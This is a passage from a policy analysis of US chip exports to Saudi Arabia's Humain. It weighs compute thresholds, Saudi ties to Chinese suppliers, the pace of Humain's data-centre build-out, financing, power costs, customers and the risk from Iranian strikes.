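Hancock reports that Schumer and others in Congress are pushing for tighter chip laws. Winter-Levy told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance.

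### How many chips are too many?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered deals for tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk to America's lead. They thought a Saudi or Emirati company that acquired more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would be on course to build frontier-scale data centres. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and they counted each Nvidia GB200 chip as about 2.5 H100s.

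| Chips | H100-equivalents at 2.5 each | Share of the 400,000 warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (deal of May 2025) | 45,000 | 11% |
| 35,000 (upper limit of the November 2025 licence) | 87,500 | 22% |
| 600,000 (Humain's plan) | 1.5 million | 375% |

Humain's licence is well below the warning level, but its plan is far above it and would need many more approvals. People who call the Saudi deal modest are usually talking about the licence, while those who call it alarming are usually talking about the plan.

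The conversion is rough, and 87,500 is probably too low because the licence is for GB300s, which are newer than the GB200. Humain's October 2026 agreement with Nvidia to install about 27,000 processors is also much closer in size to the licence than to the plan.

The warning level has become dated as data centres have grown. In May 2025 the largest AI data centre reportedly had around 200,000 H100s. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest then operating, had 946 MW of IT capacity, the power available to its computers. By Soliman's rule of thumb of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would hold around 470,000 modern chips, or nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A company with 400,000 H100-equivalents would have about a third of that computing power.

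By the same rule, 35,000 chips need about 70 MW, 7 per cent of Colossus 2's power. The full 600,000 would need 1.2 gigawatts, about a quarter more than Colossus 2. If Humain put them all on one site, the data centre would be frontier-scale by the standards of September 2026, though probably not by the standards of the year it was completed.

Who controls the chips also matters. In November 2025, Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre with Humain for his company xAI. Such a project could move frontier work abroad while leaving an American company in charge of it. That would bother the senators, who want the industry at home, more than it would bother Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

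Much smaller numbers of chips can still be dangerous. The American supercomputer El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons on 44,000 chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy acknowledged that tens of thousands of chips would be enough for some military work, but thought restricting sales at that level was impractical because anyone can rent a cluster that size.

### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales believe that refusing the Saudis would push them towards China. Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, describes the rivalry as a "compute marathon" that the United States can win only by adding capacity overseas as well as at home. Saudi data centres built on American chips would run American software and follow American security rules, and American companies could use them to serve Asia and Africa.

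The Trump administration also argues that export limits reduce American companies' revenue and market share, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said in Riyadh that there was "not a risk" of losing technology through "a friend like Saudi Arabia". The Center replies convincingly that technology can be stolen even from a friend, and that advanced hardware in the Gulf will attract Chinese and Russian spies whatever the Saudis intend.

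Washington's own policy has weakened the critics' position. In January 2026 it began reviewing licences for certain advanced chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). In November the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had approved sales by Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). It is harder to object to chips reaching China through Saudi Arabia when China can buy them directly, but the objection still holds for any chips that Washington continues to withhold.

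The two sides disagree most about what China could offer instead. Lawfare argues that Chinese firms cannot match American chips in either quality or volume. If so, a US refusal to sell would leave the Saudis short of computing power, with no alternative supplier. That undercuts the claim that America must sell or lose the market, but it strengthens Lawfare's main recommendation, which is to sell with political conditions. Washington could require the Saudis to limit their investments in Chinese AI and replace Chinese cloud services in government. Lawfare considers a complete break with China unrealistic. Rumley wants to go further and remove Chinese staff and equipment from joint projects, including those at KAUST, and from any data centre with American chips.

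China is a serious competitor in cloud services, telecoms and cameras, and selling Nvidia chips to Humain does not stop a ministry from using Huawei. Whether the sales are displacing Chinese suppliers depends on what the rest of the Saudi government buys.

### Saudi promises and Alswaha's meetings

Saudi companies have tried to reassure Washington. In 2024 Amit Midha, chief executive of Alat, the PIF-backed electronics company on whose board Alswaha sits, said it would divest from China if the United States asked, TIME reported. Rumley advised Washington to "call his bluff". In October 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said of buying Huawei equipment, "In our case, I will never do that," according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Humain was then waiting for its licence, and Amin described the promise as one of several guarantees to American officials.

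Alswaha has taken a different position on Huawei for years. When Kyodo News asked him at a G20 meeting in Japan in 2019 whether he had concerns about its products, he replied, "We don't see a problem." He said the kingdom was open to partners from East and West as long as they met its technical, regulatory and cybersecurity requirements. Min reproduced the interview in *Saudi technology minister open to using Huawei products*. In 2023 he met Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, in Shenzhen to discuss digital infrastructure and training, according to MCIT's *Alswaha Discusses Partnership to Support Growth of Regional Digital Economy* (2023).

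Alswaha returned to Shenzhen in 2026, months after Humain got its licence. MCIT's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants, Visits KAUST Innovation Hub* (2026) reports that he discussed expanding cooperation with Huawei in AI and cloud computing. He also met Chen Ning of Intellifusion to consider joint work on computer vision, smart cities and inference chips, which run trained AI models. The US Commerce Department added Intellifusion to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2020 over surveillance in Xinjiang. The listing restricts what American suppliers may sell to Intellifusion, but it does not forbid a Saudi minister to meet the company or buy from it.

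The ministry reports discussions but no purchases, so the meetings do not show that Amin broke his word. His promise covered only what Humain would buy. He runs that company and has no authority over the ministry, which can sign a cloud contract with Huawei without involving Humain. Lawfare reports that Huawei Cloud is already helping the government build a big data platform, and Alswaha's ministry has its own server-making agreement with China's Inspur.

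But the separation is less clear in practice. Alswaha is a director of Humain, and his ministry has agreed to develop government systems with the company. If Humain's products are connected to a government network that runs on Huawei equipment, Humain could keep its promise and still expose American technology to the risk the promise was meant to remove.

Alswaha's 2019 answer, that the kingdom will work with both sides and judge suppliers by its own rules, is probably the most accurate statement of Saudi policy. That is a normal position for a country that trades heavily with both, but Washington would need commitments that cover the ministries as well as Humain to rely on the kingdom as a "trusted global partner", the phrase Alswaha uses abroad. The US-Saudi AI agreement may include some, and the Commerce Department made Humain's licence conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".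 Soliman, who supports the sales, wants those requirements published, and the American Security Project wants them clarified. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements apply to anything Alswaha discussed in Shenzhen.

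## Doubts about money, power and customers

American security analysts worry about what could happen once Saudi Arabia has hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, while financial and industry observers doubt that it will acquire that many.

For most of 2026, Humain's goal was 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). S&P Global reports that the company also wants to handle about 6 per cent of the world's AI workload. Saudi Arabia aims to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. By November, Humain's 2030 goal had risen to 3 GW, an increase that *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) links to growing demand. The older figure is the fairer test, since a company that misses 1.9 GW will also miss 3 GW.

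### What is running

Humain had 1.1 MW running in its Nvidia-powered cloud on 1 September 2026 and planned to reach 35.1 MW by 2027, according to *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026). The 1.1 MW is about 1/1,700 of 1.9 GW.

The figure leaves out chips from other suppliers. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that a system built on AMD chips is also live, but does not give its size. Humain has also received 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators, towards a target of 200 MW during 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. Even at a generous 3 kilowatts (kW) each, those accelerators would need only about 3 MW.

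Humain is behind its first schedule. In August 2025 its chief executive, Amin, expected data centres in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The US government may have caused some of the delay, because it did not approve the chips until November 2025.

The delay at Oxagon, the industrial city in Neom, is harder to blame on Washington. In February 2025 Neom, whose board includes Alswaha, agreed with the Saudi developer DataVolt to have the 1.5 GW first phase of a data centre there working by 2028. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the first 100 MW is now due in 2028.

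| Humain project | Capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia-powered cloud | 1.1 MW | Running |
| Data centres by Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) | 250 MW | Construction contract signed |
| First stage at Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Under construction, due in 2028 |
| First data centre at Al-Saad, east of Riyadh | 100 MW | Out to tender |
| Whole Al-Saad campus | 6,000 MW | Contractor chosen for early infrastructure work |

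The contract with MIS is the largest firm commitment. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal* reports that MIS told the Saudi stock exchange the contract was worth more than 689 per cent of MIS's 2025 revenue, which implies roughly $2.4 billion. Together with Oxagon, the contract brings the capacity under contract or construction to 350 MW, or 18 per cent of 1.9 GW.

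The Al-Saad campus is mostly a plan. In May 2026 MEED Projects' *Humain* listed it at $47.9 billion, with no progress and a completion date of November 2029, about five years before Humain expects to reach 6 GW. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has since brought in a contractor on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which usually means before the design and price are final. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October Humain was seeking bids for the first 100 MW, at an estimated $1 billion.

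### Can it grow fast enough?

Saudi officials prefer to quote national data centre capacity, which grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. That total is a different measure from Humain's AI capacity because it includes ordinary data centres that store records and run banking systems. Informa Connect notes that a data centre needs accelerators as well as power to provide AI capacity.

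In its expansion with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, Humain plans to put about 27,000 chips in 84 MW of capacity, or 3.1 kW per chip. At that rough rate, 1.9 GW would hold about 610,000 chips, close to the 600,000 that Humain plans to buy from Nvidia, though some of those are meant for the United States.

The number of chips a megawatt can power depends heavily on what the megawatt figure includes. NVIDIA (2026) counts a Japanese project with 27,500 of its new Rubin chips as 140 MW, or 5.1 kW per chip. At that rate, 1.9 GW would power only about 370,000 chips.

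To reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, Humain alone would now have to add more than 400 MW a year, while the whole country has added about 90 MW a year since 2021. National capacity has grown by 50 to 60 per cent a year over that time, and 1.9 GW for Humain would look plausible if that rate continued and brought the country to roughly 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2030, but high percentage growth is easier from a small base. Starting from 1.1 MW, Humain would have to double its capacity about every five months, or every six months if its AMD and Qualcomm systems brought the starting point to 5 MW.

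The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal forecasts that the entire country will have 1 GW of data centre capacity by 2030, about half of what Humain wants for itself, according to MENA Startup Digest. The firm still sees plenty of room to grow, since Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of capacity per person, against around 50 in the UAE and the United States. Matching them would take about 1.9 GW nationwide. Humain therefore proposes to close the whole gap on its own in four years, and its customers would have to come largely from abroad.

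### Money

PIF has paid for most of Humain's growth so far and now wants its companies to depend on it less. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has said explicitly that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign".

Humain is therefore looking for outside investors. It hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres, and Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reported in September that the offering still had no definite timetable or size.

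Davis thinks the difficulty is that Humain would be selling shares to the public in 2029 with its data centres half built and most of the spending still to come. Investors buy into companies at that stage, but they would want to see signed customers. A listing would at least give outsiders audited accounts, so they would no longer have to piece together Humain's finances from press releases.

Amin told the *Financial Times* that the build-out would cost about $77 billion, according to EnterpriseAM, but its summary leaves unclear whether this would pay for 1.9 GW or 6.6 GW. If it covers 6.6 GW, it comes to less than $12 million per megawatt, which looks too low. The Al-Saad tender works out at about $10 million per megawatt for construction alone, and Humain's latest loan for chips adds nearly $12 million per megawatt. At those rates, 1.9 GW would cost about $41 billion and 6.6 GW more than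 $140 billion.

The new money in sight is far short of that. It includes Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash and up to $667 million that the National Infrastructure Fund agreed in November to lend Humain. The proposed $2.5 billion fund, which Humain has yet to raise, would bring the total to under $6 billion, about 14 per cent of the cost of 1.9 GW. PIF could cover much of the rest, but that would continue the dependence it wants to end.

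Most of this money also comes from the state. The economy minister chairs the National Infrastructure Fund, and the government controls Aramco, so neither deal shows that private investors are willing to take the risk.

The loans are still a step forward. In January the fund and Humain had only a non-binding framework for up to $1.2 billion, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026). They have now signed agreements for just over half that amount. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) points out that they have not disclosed the interest rate or how much Humain has drawn.

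Private lenders will have to lend more. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi AI and cloud expansion to 2030 will need up to $42 billion, including $32 billion of debt, even if developers deliver only about half of the capacity they have announced.

### Power

Up to $293 million of the November loans is for chips, and up to $373 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections. Nexithon Technologies reports that the chips would use about 25 MW and that the connections could serve up to 1 GW, forty times as much.

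The mismatch makes sense because grid connections take a long time to build, while chips quickly become outdated and are better bought later. But if customers are slow to come, Humain will have to repay a loan for connections that earn little. Also, 1 GW is only about half of the 1.9 GW target and a third of the newer one.

A connection also needs enough electricity to supply it. The National Infrastructure Fund asks data centres to aim for a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or lower, meaning they draw no more than 1.4 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. Most of the extra electricity goes on cooling, a major need in Riyadh's summers. At a ratio of 1.4, computers using 1.9 GW would require nearly 2.7 GW from the grid.

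Cheap energy is central to the Saudi case, but it saves less than the comparison with oil suggests. If electricity in the kingdom cost 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than a competitor paid, a data centre with 1 MW of computers, drawing 1.4 MW in total all year, would save about $370,000. Its chips would cost nearly $12 million at the rate implied by the loan, or about $2.9 million a year over a four-year life. The saving is worth having, but it is about an eighth of the yearly cost of the chips. A company that left the chips idle for two months would lose more than it saved on electricity all year.

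### Customers and talent

Humain does have customers. The Ministry of Commerce uses its cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, and Adobe is moving some of its regional AI work onto Humain's Qualcomm chips. Humain reports that its Nvidia cloud is more than 90 per cent used. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* presents this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. Demand may well exceed the present supply, but 90 per cent of the cloud's 1.1 MW is about 1 MW, which is very little evidence about demand for 1,900 MW.

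The larger deals are less certain:

- In November 2025 Amin said that the video start-up Luma AI had contracted for all 100 MW of a planned joint-venture data centre, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. A contract is stronger than a framework, but the data centre was still a plan.
- The cloud company Nebius would take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, half of the first stage. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes this as a preliminary framework agreement.
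- An unnamed American customer would take 50 MW of the 84 MW in the October expansion with Nvidia, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) first reported.

According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), the first 14 MW of the October deal, with 6,000 chips, is planned for late 2026. The other 70 MW, including all of the American customer's share, is due in mid-2027 and still subject to final agreements. If that customer withdrew, Humain would lose 60 per cent of the expansion.

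Humain did not make clear whether the 84 MW adds to its earlier targets. The 1.1 MW already running, the first 14 MW and the 20 MW reserved for Humain's own cloud total 35.1 MW, exactly what the company had promised seven weeks earlier for 2027, so probably only the American customer's 50 MW is new.

Humain also plans to attract customers by investing in them. Amin says its $10 billion venture fund, which could launch by the end of 2026, will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Soliman, who supports the chip sales, called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The plan may work, but investors reading Humain's accounts would need to separate customers who chose its data centres from those it had paid to use them.

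When the National Infrastructure Fund completes the financing of a project, customers must have contracted for at least half of the capacity or be in "advanced negotiation" for it. This is a useful safeguard, but allowing "advanced negotiation" could weaken it considerably.

There is much less evidence on talent. The ministry counts just over 17,000 workers in data and AI, which is a small workforce, but the figure doesn't show whether employers are struggling to hire. A company can qualify for the venture fund by bringing jobs instead of buying compute, which suggests that Humain considers skilled people scarce. Building competitive models takes rarer skills than running a data centre, which needs relatively few staff. Humain's own answer to the shortage is a learning platform for everyone from students to executives, which is not due to launch until 2027 (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils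 December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*).

### War

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers* that the attacks knocked the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and warned of a prolonged recovery.

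None of the three sites was in Saudi Arabia, and Hancock, writing six months later, mentions no strike on a Saudi data centre. That is only slightly reassuring to a customer choosing where to build, because Dammam, one of Humain's first two locations, is on the Gulf coast close to Bahrain. Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is much further from Iran.

The war has slowed investment without stopping it. By late May, according to The Next Web, some developers were delaying decisions and Pure Data Center Group had paused its own in the Middle East. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* found that investors expected companies to spread their data across more places, to Europe's benefit, but not to abandon the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, calls it "misguided" to treat the strikes as the end of the region's ambitions.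 Events have so far supported him. In September, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, found the Gulf states pressing ahead even though data centres had become repeated targets.

Spreading work across several regions protects a bank better than it protects a company training a large model. The bank can keep a copy of its systems in Frankfurt. A company that rents 50 MW of chips in one place would struggle to find another 50 MW at short notice, so Humain's largest prospective customers are also the most exposed.

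### Humain's reply

Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September that its timeline remained on track despite the war. Its supporters point to cheap energy, the sevenfold growth in national capacity and many partners, including Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and Microsoft. DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, expects energy, connectivity and geography to make the kingdom one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). Nanda is not neutral, since he is building Oxagon with Humain, but his timetable is more believable than the official one because it allows until 2034 to 2036.

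The partnerships with Nvidia and AMD are weak evidence of customer demand, because both companies are suppliers that get paid when Humain buys chips, whether or not anyone rents them. Nebius and the unnamed American company would be better evidence, because they would be paying Humain.

"On track" can only refer to the targets for 2030 and 2034, because Humain had already missed the opening it planned for the second quarter of 2026. A company could start slowly and still catch up, especially once it has grid connections and export licences. To keep to its new schedule, Humain will need a final agreement and working chips by June 2027, when the American customer's 50 MW is due.
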